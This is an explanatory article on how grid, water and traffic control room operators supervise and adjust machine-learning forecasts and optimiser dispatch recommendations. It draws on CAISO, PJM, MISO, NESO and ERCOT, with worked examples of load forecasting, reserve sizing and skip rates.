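# How control room operators supervise and override machine-learning forecasts and optimisers in power grids, water systems and traffic

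## What control room operators do and where machine learning enters their work

Control room operators supervise electricity grids, water systems and major road networks around the clock. They watch measurements from the field and send instructions to power stations, pumps, valves and road signs. They usually also have a forecast, such as demand over the next few hours, and often a set of recommended actions from an optimiser, which is software that computes actions from forecasts, costs and limits. Machine learning, in which software fits a model to past data, now produces a growing share of the forecasts and a much smaller share of the recommendations.

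Operators override a tool when they change, reject or stop its output. To do this well, they have to recognise a bad output in the time available, and what a bad output looks like depends on the tool and on where in their work they use it.

### A shift on the grid

A system operator is the organisation that balances and secures a power grid, such as NESO in Great Britain, CAISO in California or ERCOT in Texas. American documents often also use the term for the person at the desk. The organisation has to match supply to demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its target, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If it falls far enough, protective equipment starts disconnecting customers.

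A shift begins with a handover, in which the outgoing operator reports which lines are out for maintenance, which plants have broken down and what the weather is doing. The incoming operator checks the forecasts for demand and for wind and solar output. Demand minus wind and solar output is the net load, which other plants must supply. Some of those plants take hours to start, so the system operator decides a day ahead which of them to run. Engineers call this decision commitment, and staff revise it as the forecast changes. They also hold some capacity in reserve in case the forecast is wrong or a power station trips.

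Dispatch happens closer to delivery and means instructing plants and batteries to change their output. In the American markets, software recalculates those instructions about every five minutes. Between recalculations, a fixed control loop called automatic generation control adjusts the output of selected plants every few seconds without operator action.

Another chain of software is used to predict overloads before they happen. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements from the network and sends commands to equipment. A state estimator reconciles the measurements into one consistent model of the network and fills in values for meters that have failed. Contingency analysis then removes each important line or generator from that model in turn and calculates what would overload. If losing one line would overload another, the operator acts in advance, typically by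 lowering one plant's output and raising another's. The estimator and the contingency analysis are part of the energy management system, the control room's main software for monitoring and testing the network.

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, listed nine groups of tasks on which reliability depends and fourteen systems that staff rely on to do them. It found little connection between those systems. Staff read each output separately and draw the conclusion themselves, often while handling several tasks with different deadlines. A new forecasting tool therefore gives them another output to reconcile with the others.

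### The same work in water and on roads

A water control room has similar SCADA screens, but its operators usually have more time to act. Treated water sits in tanks and service reservoirs, so a wrong demand forecast shows up as a level that drifts over hours. The operator monitors levels, flows, pressures and water quality, and works largely through setpoints, which are target values, such as a chlorine dose or a pressure, that a controller then holds. The pump schedule is the counterpart of commitment and dispatch. It fills tanks while electricity is cheap and keeps enough water in them for the morning peak. In wastewater systems, the forecasts cover rain and inflow, and the operator has to judge how much storage to empty before a storm. Operators don't always have the extra time, because water with a wrong chemical dose can leave the treatment works long before a laboratory result comes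 back.

Operators in road traffic centres have no storage to draw on and do not control the drivers. Detectors count vehicles and measure speeds, and cameras let the operator confirm the detector readings. The operator can then close lanes, set message signs, send out patrols or change signal timings. Traffic forecasts exist, but much of the work starts with an unforeseen crash or breakdown. The closest equivalent to dispatching a power station is setting a speed limit or a signal plan, which software often does by itself. Drivers follow instructions less reliably than power stations do, so the operator has to keep checking whether an instruction had any effect.

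### How a load forecast comes about

Demand for electricity follows the clock, the calendar and the weather, and it tends to stay close to where it was an hour ago. A bare-bones forecast for a given hour adds up those influences:

forecast = usual demand for that hour and type of day + (megawatts per degree × departure from normal temperature) + (a share of the latest forecast error)

Suppose the usual demand at six o'clock on a winter Tuesday is 30,000 MW. The forecast temperature is two degrees below normal and each degree adds 400 MW, so the model adds 800 MW. Demand in the past hour ran 300 MW above the demand forecast, and the model adds half of that, 150 MW. The model's forecast is therefore 30,950 MW.

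Real forecasts have many more terms, and the relationship with temperature is curved because both heating and air conditioning use power. Machine learning is useful here because it can fit curved and complicated relationships without anyone specifying them in advance. Forecasters usually combine several models. ERCOT has in-house tools for forecasting two newer quantities, the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible users. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes how seven types of model each produce a forecast and the tool averages them, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. PJM, the largest system operator in the United States, also blends several models into its load forecast.

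Even a well-fitted forecast inherits the errors of the weather forecast it relies on. When Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, announced plans to use a Google weather model, its finance chief said that one degree of error can shift demand by about 100 MW, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026). Errors in demand, solar and wind forecasts also do not reliably cancel out. The Alan Turing Institute's *Short-term forecasting in low-carbon energy systems* gives the example of a weather front crossing Britain, which changes temperature, cloud and wind together. If the front arrives an hour later than forecast, all three forecasts can be wrong in the same hour.

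### From forecast to instruction

The optimiser takes the net load as given and, in its simplest form, chooses each plant's output to minimise the total cost of meeting that load. The outputs must add up to the net load, no plant may exceed its capacity, and no line may carry more than its limit.

For example, two plants might have to meet a net load of 1,000 MW. Plant A can produce 700 MW at £40 per megawatt-hour, and plant B can produce 500 MW at £60. The cheapest solution runs A at full output and takes 300 MW from B, for £46,000 an hour. If contingency analysis shows that with A above 600 MW, the loss of one line would overload another, A must be limited to 600 MW and B must supply 400 MW. This costs £48,000 an hour, so protecting against the loss of that line adds £2,000 an hour. Commitment is a harder version of the same problem because it adds yes-or-no choices (start this plant or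 leave it off), start-up costs and minimum running times.

This calculation involves no machine learning. If it is given a net load of 900 MW and the true figure turns out to be 1,000 MW, it returns the cheapest plan for 900 MW, and reserve and automatic generation control have to cover the missing 100 MW. An operator who dislikes a recommended dispatch may be disagreeing with the forecast behind it, a line limit or a price, and the remedy differs in each case.

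### Telling the tools apart

Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, defines machine learning as systems that learn from data rather than follow hard-coded instructions. This excludes fixed rules, such as an alarm threshold or "start the pump when the tank falls below two metres". People mislabel optimisers as machine learning because their output looks clever and changes with conditions. A practical way to tell the three apart is to ask what someone would have to change to get a different answer in the same situation. In machine learning, it is the training data or the model fitted to it. In an optimiser, it is an explicit cost, limit or objective, and in a rule, it is a line that someone wrote.

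ERCOT uses machine learning for its battery and large-load forecasts and an optimiser for its five-minute dispatch. It uses a rule-based check to catch strange prices in the results. ERCOT describes this check as slow and error-prone, with some faults liable to go unnoticed for more than six months. A machine-learning replacement was in development in 2025. ERCOT's analysts found that most of the strange prices came from bad input data, not from errors in the optimiser's calculations.

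The line between machine learning and traditional statistical methods is less clear than the definitions suggest. ERCOT's document contrasts machine learning with traditional linear models in its introduction, then lists linear regression as a machine-learning technique a few pages later. Many utilities have forecast demand with regression for decades, and whether a survey counts them as using machine learning depends partly on how the respondent defines the term.

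### Advisory, approval and automatic mode

Tools that work the same way can differ in how much they may do without a person. In advisory mode, the tool informs or recommends, and the operator carries out any action separately. In approval mode, it prepares an action that takes effect only when an operator accepts it. In automatic mode, it acts by itself within set limits, and an operator can stop or replace its action.

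These roughly match the modes in a November 2024 white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) on AI and machine learning in real-time operations.

| Mode | NERC's term | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Decision support | Nothing happens | A solar forecast on a screen |
| Approval | Co-pilot | The action waits | A proposed dispatch that needs acceptance |
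| Automatic | Active control | The action goes ahead | Automatic generation control; many motorway speed limits |

Tools can advise operators or act automatically, with or without machine learning. Automatic generation control has acted by itself for decades without machine learning, while most of the machine learning in grid control rooms only advises. A load forecast is nominally advisory, but it is much closer to automatic mode for the operator where market software uses the latest forecast every few minutes unless someone intervenes.

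NERC is the not-for-profit corporation that writes and enforces binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In an alert, NERC (2026) reminded companies that they "must continue to comply with applicable Reliability Standards". One of these, PER-005, requires grid organisations to list their real-time reliability tasks and train staff to perform them, as Cassiadoro and colleagues note. The 2024 white paper is not binding, so a utility can ignore its modes and its preference for leaving the final decision to a person.

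All of these modes carry two hazards. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss problems it doesn't flag, despite contrary evidence. For example, an operator might accept a low demand forecast when the meters already show high demand. The second hazard is being out of the loop, which means no longer following the system closely enough to take over from the tool. This tends to develop over months in which the tool works well, and it becomes visible when the tool stops working.

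Drawing on decades of their own control room experience, Cassiadoro and colleagues list six conditions that control room staff set before they will accept a tool. One is that staff can take manual control when the tool goes wrong.

### How much machine learning is in use

A survey in NERC's white paper drew 47 responses. Load forecasting was the most advanced use of machine learning, and some staff did not know that a tool they were using was machine learning. The survey had too few responses to give reliable industry-wide percentages, and it describes 2024. Its most useful finding is that some users were unaware, because a learned forecast most deserves distrust in weather unlike anything in its training data, and someone who thinks it is a formula has no particular reason to distrust it then.

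CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 people in 26 countries between late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them from system operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* then selected five uses based on their maturity and the interest in them: renewable forecasting, checks on whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. Six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States exchanged experiences in September 2024. Most were still exploring machine learning for forecasting and for setting reserves, according to a brief by AEMO, the Australian market operator.

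By late 2025 some of that exploring had turned into daily use. The clearest case is Quartz Solar, a machine-learning forecast of solar output that draws on satellite images and weather data. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reports that NESO's control room uses it to help decide how much reserve to buy. The developer's announcement, Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*, says it is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier tools and halves large errors. NESO's project record reports a 20% cut in mean absolute error, the average size of a miss regardless of direction. Both can be true, since they measure different things and probably start from different baselines. Large errors matter most to an operator buying reserve, because reserve is meant to cover them.

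ERCOT's battery and large-load forecasts were also running by August 2025, with horizons from two hours to a week. They appear in a web tool that staff use to analyse market activity, so they too are advisory. Zheng describes a tool that New England's system operator developed to show the control room how likely transmission outages are in approaching bad weather.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are entering grid operations through paperwork. CAISO staff spend long hours reviewing requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* announced a pilot with the software firm OATI to speed up these reviews, and a DISTRIBUTECH conference abstract, *Here, at last*, later described deployment in an operating environment. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports a 2026 event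 where the firm brought CAISO and others together to discuss field experience. Because OATI sells the product, its account is weak evidence of how well the tool performs, though reasonable evidence that it is used outside the laboratory. An assistant from the research institute EPRI, which answers plain-English questions about alarms, is less advanced. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* presented it in March 2026 as an early-stage demonstration that had recently gained basic suggested actions. EPRI says the design eliminates invented answers, but the slides give no test results.

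Conventional optimisers still handle most dispatch. ERCOT lists power-flow optimisation only as a potential use of machine learning, attractive because the current calculation is slow enough to limit how many cases staff can study in real time. NESO's Volta programme would apply machine learning to dispatch decisions as well as forecasts.

Any list like this is incomplete, and regulators do not have a complete one either. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses after concluding that the real extent "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported. A month later, an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why.

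## Adjusting a demand or renewable forecast

Operators who distrust a forecast usually add or subtract megawatts before the commitment or dispatch software uses it, and rarely change the forecasting model itself. The optimiser then solves for the adjusted figure. CAISO calls this adjustment imbalance conformance or load conformance. One adjustment can change the instructions for dozens of plants, so it has a wider effect than rejecting a single instruction. Control rooms measure such rejections with the skip rate, the share of cheaper balancing volume that operators pass over for more expensive volume.

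All the organised American markets let operators adjust the inputs and outputs of their software, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) by CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs CAISO ‘Load Conformance’ Practices* reports that FERC, the federal energy regulator, has approved tariff language describing how CAISO makes these adjustments.

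Because the optimiser works on net load, operators can correct a renewable forecast by adjusting demand. If the solar forecast is 500 MW too high, adding 500 MW to demand makes the optimiser schedule the right total from other plants. On 14 and 15 March 2025, CAISO's operators raised the demand forecast by 2,500 MW or more in some daytime hours. The department links those adjustments to plants straying from their schedules and to unusually low solar output, so errors in the demand forecast were probably not the cause. The log of adjustments is therefore not a reliable list of demand errors.

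### Comparing the models and checking their inputs

The operator first compares the available models, then checks their inputs and recent errors and decides whether to adjust the forecast. For any adjustment, the operator sets an end time, records the reason and scores the adjustment afterwards.

PJM (2023) describes eight models behind its hourly load forecast, which looks seven days ahead. Four are neural networks, machine-learning models that fit many simple linked functions to past data. One of these relies on temperature, one on an index that includes humidity, and two have settings for sudden changes in the weather. Two others search the archive for similar days, one of which lets the dispatcher choose from several. The last two blend other forecasts, giving the most weight to the best performers. Dispatchers adjust the forecast throughout the shift with help from a forecasting team.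 An earlier presentation, PJM (2020), says they base their changes on "experience and judgement".

The comparison is most useful when the models disagree. If the temperature-based network is 2,000 MW below the one built for sudden changes, and a cold front is approaching, the operator needs to find out when the front will arrive. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share a weather forecast. PJM averages forecasts from three weather vendors and adjusts their weights according to performance. On hot weekdays its load can change by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, so a two-degree error in the shared forecast could shift all the weather-based models by about 5,000 MW in the same direction.

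MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, produces a forecast by combining a neural network with linear regression. Staff can adjust the forecast before it goes to its users, who send back comments. It informs both commitment decisions made more than 16 hours ahead and the five-minute market, so a mistaken adjustment can lead to starting a slow plant that isn't needed the next day. MISO also buys forecasts from several vendors, each with its own biases. *LAF-Net* (Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that learns how to combine them. If it works in daily use, it will take over some of the work of comparing the vendors' forecasts, and operators will need another way to see when the vendors disagree.

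When faulty inputs cause a forecast error, the lasting fix is to correct the data. At the January session of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), staff described a battery whose remote measurements had been mistakenly included in the area's load. The real-time forecast followed the false load, and on the day they showed, the demand forecasts spanned a range of about 10% of the day's maximum. An operator could have cancelled the error with an adjustment, but only until the battery changed its output. An alarm for abnormal inputs would help staff find such a fault sooner.

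When an area in the western real-time market asks customers to cut their electricity use, CAISO's forecasters need the schedule in advance. Under the older process, the area emailed the forecasters, who had to include the event only if it was at least 5% of forecast demand. They tested smaller events first to see whether including them would help. CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026) describes an automated service that includes every submitted schedule by default, so an operator who also subtracts the reduction by hand will now count it twice.

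Correcting for recent error carries the same risk. The simple load model described earlier had already added 150 MW after demand came in 300 MW above forecast, so an operator who adds another 300 MW brings the total correction to 450 MW. The operator has to know how the model adjusts for its own errors before correcting for them.

Checks on wind and solar forecasts mostly cover conditions that the forecasts don't represent well. PJM's staff have tools that check for turbine icing and for winds strong enough to make turbines shut down, since either can cut output even when the wind forecast is correct. For the next few minutes of solar output, CAISO uses persistence, a fixed method that carries the latest output forward along the plant's usual daily curve and works until the cloud cover changes. The method also needs a year of metered data, and in January 2026 CAISO planned to let newer solar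 farms use the curve of a similar plant within 50 miles. An operator supervising a forecast based on another plant's curve has to monitor cloud cover at both sites.

### Setting the size and end time, and scoring the result

An operator who knows the cause of an error can often estimate its size. *Temperature-load sensitivity study for adjusting MISO day-ahead load forecast* (2016) describes how MISO operators checked the output of commercial forecasting software every day and corrected the discrepancies they expected. The study measured how load responds to temperature so that they could calculate the correction. If the temperature is running one degree below forecast and each degree of cold adds 400 MW of load, the operator raises the forecast by 400 MW. An operator who only feels that the forecast "looks low" has no basis for deciding how much to adjust it or when to stop.

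The end time matters because an adjustment stays in place after the reason for it has passed unless someone removes it. At PJM, an adjustment to the hourly forecast also affects the five-minute forecast, which is a smooth curve joining recently measured load to the hourly forecast over the next six hours. A formula with no machine learning produces this curve, which follows the hourly forecast even when that forecast is wrong. If an operator adjusts the forecast for a front expected at five o'clock, the adjustment should expire, or come up for review, soon after the front has passed.

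To score an adjustment, the control room has to keep both forecasts:

gain = size of the model's error − size of the adjusted forecast's error

Suppose the model forecasts demand of 30,000 MW, the operator adds 400 MW, and actual demand is 30,300 MW. The adjustment reduces the error from 300 MW to 100 MW. If actual demand were 30,100 MW, the same adjustment would increase the error from 100 MW to 300 MW.

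PJM's forecasting team reviews its forecast errors daily and writes an explanation of them each month. It also runs backcasts, which usually means rerunning the model with the weather that actually occurred, to separate error caused by the weather forecast from error caused by the model. The dispatcher's adjustments also contribute to the error, but their effect can be measured only if the unadjusted forecast is saved.

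How an adjustment should be scored also depends on the reason recorded for it. Operators sometimes believe a forecast but raise it anyway because they want more capacity running than it would bring on. This will usually make the forecast less accurate, but accuracy is the wrong way to judge an adjustment made for that reason.

### How much cover to add

The right amount of extra capacity depends on how uncertain the forecast is and how the costs of a shortage and a surplus compare. If a 30,000 MW forecast has normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 600 MW, its average absolute error is about 480 MW, or 1.6%. For comparison, RTO Insider reported PJM's error on hourly peaks in November 2025 as 1.17%, and CAISO put the average day-ahead error across three western areas at about 2.3% in mid-2026.

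Let each megawatt of shortage cost $2,000 for the hour and each megawatt of surplus cost $50. The operator should keep adding cover as long as the next megawatt is expected to save more than it costs. If p is the chance that the existing cover is enough, the next megawatt saves $2,000 with probability 1 − p and wastes $50 with probability p. The two balance when

2,000 × (1 − p) = 50 × p, so p = 2,000 / 2,050 = 97.6%

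In a normal distribution, the 97.6% point lies 1.97 standard deviations above the average. The cover is therefore 1.97 × 600 MW, or about 1,180 MW, and the operator should plan for 31,180 MW. This cover reduces the expected combined cost of shortage and surplus from about $491,000 an hour to about $70,000.

Suppose the system operator already holds 800 MW of reserve against the same forecast error, so only 380 MW of the 1,180 MW adjustment is needed. An operator who doesn't know this and adds the full 1,180 MW ends up with 1,980 MW of cover. The chance of a shortage drops from 2.4% to about 0.05%, but the extra surplus costs $40,000 an hour and avoids only about $11,000 in expected shortage costs. The operator also needs to know what each reserve is for. If the 800 MW is there to replace a power station that trips, it isn't free to cover a forecast error, and the full adjustment is right.

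The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that forecast errors are normally distributed. In 2025, CAISO's net load exceeded the day-ahead forecast by up to 6,500 MW, while the median error was about −150 MW and the 97.5th percentile about 2,600 MW. A normal distribution fitted to that median and percentile would produce an error of at least 6,500 MW in one quarter-hour interval about every 27 years.

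Estimating the far end of the distribution from data is hard too. CAISO sizes its day-ahead cover with a regression on 180 past days, a statistical method close to machine learning. At the 97.5th percentile, the estimate depends on only four or five of those days. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring repeated the calculation and found that only 1% of the coefficients at that percentile were statistically significant. The tool is therefore least informative in the conditions where a shortage would do the most harm, which is a good reason to let a person who can look at the weather choose the percentile.

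### CAISO's adjustments from 2023 to 2025

CAISO's operators make that choice each day. After the day-ahead market closes, a run called residual unit commitment checks whether enough physical capacity will be available, and operators can add a margin to the load that capacity has to meet. Under CAISO's procedure, they should use the 50th percentile of net load uncertainty in moderate conditions and may use the 75th or 97.5th when load or uncertainty is high. The department had no record of the percentiles chosen in 2025, so it inferred them from the size of the margins.

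| Percentile aimed for | Share of days in 2025 | Average margin when applied | Share of intervals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th | 4% | 2,732 MW | 98% |
| 75th | 11% | 1,558 MW | 89% |
| 50th | 33% | 1,052 MW (midday hours) or 1,538 MW (peak hours only) | 79% or 81% |
| No margin | 52% | none | – |

By the cost formula, the 97.5th percentile makes sense when a shortage costs 39 times as much as a surplus, and the 50th when they cost the same. Both can be reasonable. When a forecast is too low on a mild day, operators call on batteries or a fast-starting gas plant, which costs far less than cutting off customers. The 50th-percentile margins covered about 80% of intervals, well above the nominal 50%, partly because the regression predicts the worst quarter-hour in each hour and the margin then applies to all four.

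Operators made larger adjustments closer to delivery. CAISO runs its market again about an hour ahead, then every 15 minutes and every five minutes, and operators can enter a different adjustment in each run. Between six and seven in the evening, when solar output has faded and demand is still high, the average adjustment in 2025 was about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market and 430 MW in the five-minute market. The hour-ahead adjustments followed a similar pattern to the 15-minute ones. The largest evening averages were about 400 MW higher in 2023 and 2024, while the five-minute adjustments hardly changed over the three years. But the highest morning average rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025.

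CAISO's operators adjust the demand forecast partly to secure ramping capacity, meaning plants that are running below their maximum and can increase output quickly. Raising demand by 1,000 MW in the hour-ahead run brings in 1,000 MW of extra imports and generation. If the five-minute run then uses a lower figure, some of that capacity remains available to increase output. A 1,400 MW adjustment is therefore not evidence that the load model was 1,400 MW wrong. If operators had only been correcting the forecast, they would have had reason to enter a similar adjustment in the five-minute market, although part of the gap may arise because a forecast made five minutes ahead needs less correction.

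Unlike CAISO's operators, those in most other areas of the western real-time market made larger adjustments, relative to their load, in the five-minute market than in the 15-minute one. The large increase in CAISO's morning and evening adjustments began in 2017, according to its Department of Market Monitoring.

The adjustments affect costs most clearly through prices. The department says the larger early adjustments contributed to higher evening prices in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute market, but it doesn't give a total for the difference. CAISO also pays the shortfall when a plant runs on instruction and market prices don't cover its expenses. Such payments linked to residual unit commitment rose by 72% in 2025, to $47.4 million, although operators had cut their average adjustment there by 43%, from 656 to 370 MW. That run needed more capacity mainly because of an increase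 in virtual supply, which consists of financial offers with no power plant behind them. The size of the operators' adjustments is therefore not a reliable measure of the payments, or the reverse.

### How CAISO cut its adjustments in 2026

CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2025) traced an earlier fall in those payments to a change staff made in December 2023 to how they estimate the day-ahead margin. In late December 2025, CAISO began a pilot to address the root causes of real-time adjustments. The April *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reported that the hour-ahead adjustment averaged 50 MW in peak hours in January and February 2026, compared with 1,400 MW in the same months of 2025. Operators used it 1.3% of the time in January and 0.5% in February.

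CAISO reported that power transfers in the 15-minute and five-minute markets matched better as a result. It also found more capacity ready to ramp in most five-minute intervals than a year before, which weakens the argument that large adjustments were needed to secure it. However, the comparison is imperfect because California had added batteries in the meantime, and they were discharging more than 12,000 MW at evening peaks. The pilot shows that operators could do without nearly all of the adjustment in a quiet winter, but it ended in early March, before a heatwave in the middle of that month and well before summer.

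CAISO made a more lasting change on 1 May, when its day-ahead market began to buy imbalance reserves, which are capacity that can move up or down if net load differs from the day-ahead forecast. The market now puts an explicit price on reserve capacity that operators had been securing by adjusting the forecast. In June, operators added a margin to the forecast in only 19 hours, on two consecutive days, and by at most 810 MW, according to the July session of the *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026).

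Operators' earlier choices are now evidence in a dispute over how much of this reserve to buy. The reserve initially covers the 90th percentile of uncertainty, and CAISO will consider raising that to the 97.5th in every hour. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring objects that operators aimed that high on only 4% of days, so the requirement may be much too high most of the time. The objection is persuasive for mild days, but it depends on operators having recognised the dangerous days in advance, and nobody has published a test of that.

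### Do human adjustments improve forecasts?

The best evidence on adjusting forecasts comes from supply-chain companies. Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in which staff could change a statistical system's output. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction. The researchers attributed this to optimism.

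Large and small adjustments may differ because people make large ones when they know something the model doesn't, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they feel they ought to do something. The same probably applies in a control room. An operator who knows that a factory has shut down has useful information, whereas taking 80 MW off a 30,000 MW forecast is a change well within the forecast's normal error. A minimum size for adjustments would be an easy rule to try.

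The finding on upward adjustments applies less well to control rooms. Sales staff who forecast too high are usually hoping for sales, whereas an operator who plans too high may be responding correctly to the harm a shortage would cause. Operators also see the outcome within hours, so they can learn from it faster than someone who forecasts monthly sales.

There is little evidence on whether grid operators' adjustments make forecasts more accurate, because published figures rarely separate the model's forecast from the adjusted one. CAISO reported that most of its error on peaks in late 2025 came from forecasting too high, but this doesn't show whether operators reduced the model's error or added to it. The winter pilot measured how rarely operators adjusted the forecast and how closely the markets aligned, but it did not compare accuracy with and without the adjustments. A system operator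 could answer the question for its own control room by saving both forecasts for a year and comparing their accuracy by the reason for each adjustment, its size and its direction.

### Holidays and extreme weather

A common warning in 2024 was that machine-learning forecasts fail on holidays and in extreme weather. These are separate problems, and only the second has much to do with weather models. Holidays are difficult because people behave differently and each holiday comes once a year. "Thanksgiving Day, for example, is like no other day of the year," a PJM meteorologist said in PJM Inside Lines' *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*. Ten years of data contain only ten Thanksgivings, in varying weather. A better temperature forecast doesn't solve this, but an operator may still improve the demand forecast by picking out the most similar past holiday.

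The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a machine-learning model into operation in February 2025, and the United States weather service followed in December. On ordinary measures, such models match or beat older models that calculate the physics of the atmosphere. However, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer, Zscheischler and Engelke, 2025) found that a leading physics-based model did better than several learned ones on record heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to forecast temperatures too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and both errors make a load forecast too low. The study tested models older than those now in operation, so its result may be out of date for some of them. Until someone repeats the study on current models, an operator facing a possible record should compare forecasts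 from both kinds of model.

The 2024 warning was too broad even for load models, since PJM has built some specifically for sudden changes in the weather. It also did not cover a newer problem with growing demand. CAISO trains its demand models on data that can reach back to 2022. Where data centres and other large users have pushed demand up since then, the models can forecast too low because part of their training data comes from years with lower load. Models that rely on weather are affected most. This error is steady and appears on ordinary days, so it should be fixed with better data on the large users rather than by operators adding the same megawatts every evening.

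The official inquiries found that forecast error played a real but limited part in the worst events. In August 2020 a heatwave led CAISO to order rotating power cuts on two evenings. The joint analysis by CAISO and the state's two energy agencies (2021) attributed the cuts to heat beyond planning assumptions, too little capacity for the hours after sunset, and faults in the day-ahead market. Electricity suppliers had scheduled over 3,000 MW too little demand for the peak on each day. CAISO's own forecast was much closer, but the residual commitment run, which should have made up the difference, still let through exports that the physical supply could not support. On the second evening a rapid fall in wind output worsened the shortage. Operators had utilities disconnect about 1,000 MW of customers on the first evening and 500 MW on the second. A larger adjustment to the demand forecast would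 have run into the same fault in the commitment run, which CAISO changed that September so that the software could cut lower-priority exports first.

Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, combined a holiday with extreme weather. The inquiry by FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies (2023) found that many grid organisations in the eastern United States had forecast too little demand. In PJM, demand on the evening of 23 December exceeded the day-ahead forecast by roughly 8,000 MW, after temperatures had fallen faster than in any earlier storm on its records. By the next morning, nearly 47,000 MW of PJM's generation was unavailable. Its operators called on emergency generation and on customers paid to cut their use, and appealed to the public to save power. PJM avoided power cuts, but utilities further south had disconnected about 5,400 MW of demand at the worst point. The cold raised demand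 and disabled power stations at the same time, and reserves sized only from past forecast errors do not allow for that combination, however good the load model is.

In the storm of late January 2026, PJM erred in the other direction. Its load was among its highest ever in winter, yet PJM officials told their operating committee that they had overestimated it, with relatively high errors, RTO Insider reported. After Elliott, a cautious dispatcher would choose to err on that side, but a model could also do so by giving too much weight to one extreme storm. If dispatchers raised the forecast on purpose, they need only check that the extra cover was worth its cost, whereas a model that forecasts too high needs retraining. PJM can tell which happened only by comparing the forecast before and after its dispatchers changed it.

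## Accepting or rejecting a recommended dispatch

Adjusting a forecast changes the problem that the optimiser solves. The operator then has to decide whether to send the solution. In Great Britain, engineers make this decision in the Balancing Mechanism, the market through which NESO changes the output of power stations, batteries and other units close to delivery. Owners submit offers, which are prices for raising a unit's output, and bids, which are prices for lowering it. Charging a battery counts as lowering its output.

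### How the Open Balancing Platform produces instructions

NESO's control room uses the Open Balancing Platform to instruct batteries and small units in bulk. The platform went live in December 2023, and NESO has since been moving other functions onto it from older software. NESO's *Answers to your questions*, a collection of replies from industry events between 2023 and early 2026, describes how the parts work together.

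Every five minutes, an older dispatch algorithm computes the cheapest output for each unit that would meet predicted demand within the network's limits. It adds these outputs into a target for each zone, which is a group of units that one desk handles, such as all the country's batteries. The national balancing engineer checks the targets and issues them to the desks. The platform's own optimiser then looks for the cheapest set of instructions that meets the target for batteries or for small units. The instructions must stay within each unit's maximum output and ramp rate (how fast it can change output) and meet its minimum running time. NESO planned to replace the older algorithm with a new national optimiser during 2026.

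Before the optimiser runs, the engineer can reshape the short-term demand prediction and tag units affected by a network limit. If a line out of a region is full, the platform will not raise the output of tagged units behind it. After the optimiser runs, the engineer sees the price of each proposed instruction and can remove any before sending the rest. This is approval mode, although one approval can cover dozens of instructions. The engineer can also instruct a unit by hand through the older system.

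Suppose the target for the battery zone is an extra 200 MW.

| Battery | Offer price per MWh | Available | Recommended | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £70 | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| B | £75 | 80 MW | 80 MW | 0 |
| C | £82 | 60 MW | 20 MW | 60 MW |
| D | £95 | 60 MW | 0 | 40 MW |

The recommended set costs £14,640 an hour. If the engineer knows that more output from B would overload a line, C and D have to supply that output instead, and the cost rises to £15,720. The engineer can tag B before the optimiser runs, or delete B's instruction afterwards and replace the 80 MW from other units. The power flows are the same either way, but the statistics can differ.

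As NESO describes them, none of the steps from target to instruction uses machine learning. The dispatch tools are optimisers, and the first tool for relieving network limits in bulk follows rules. The demand predictor uses the Box-Jenkins method, a decades-old statistical technique that extrapolates from recent values and errors. NESO has copied it onto the new platform and hopes to add machine learning later. Machine learning is used at an earlier stage, in the solar forecast already described. NESO is also rebuilding its national demand forecasts with machine learning, but it has delayed their release to the third quarter after problems with an IT migration, according to its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026).

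### What the skip rate measures

NESO calculates the skip rate separately for each five-minute period, and separately for bids and offers:

skip rate = cheaper volume passed over / total volume accepted for energy balancing

In the example, the cheapest 200 MW consists of A, B and 20 MW from C. An engineer who deletes B's instruction skips 80 MW of that, so the skip rate is 80 / 200 = 40%. If the engineer tags B instead, the method should treat B as unavailable. The cheapest available set then includes C and D, and the skip rate is zero.

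The skip rate is also a poor guide to cost. Replacing B with 80 MW at £76 would still give a skip rate of 40% but would add only £80 an hour.

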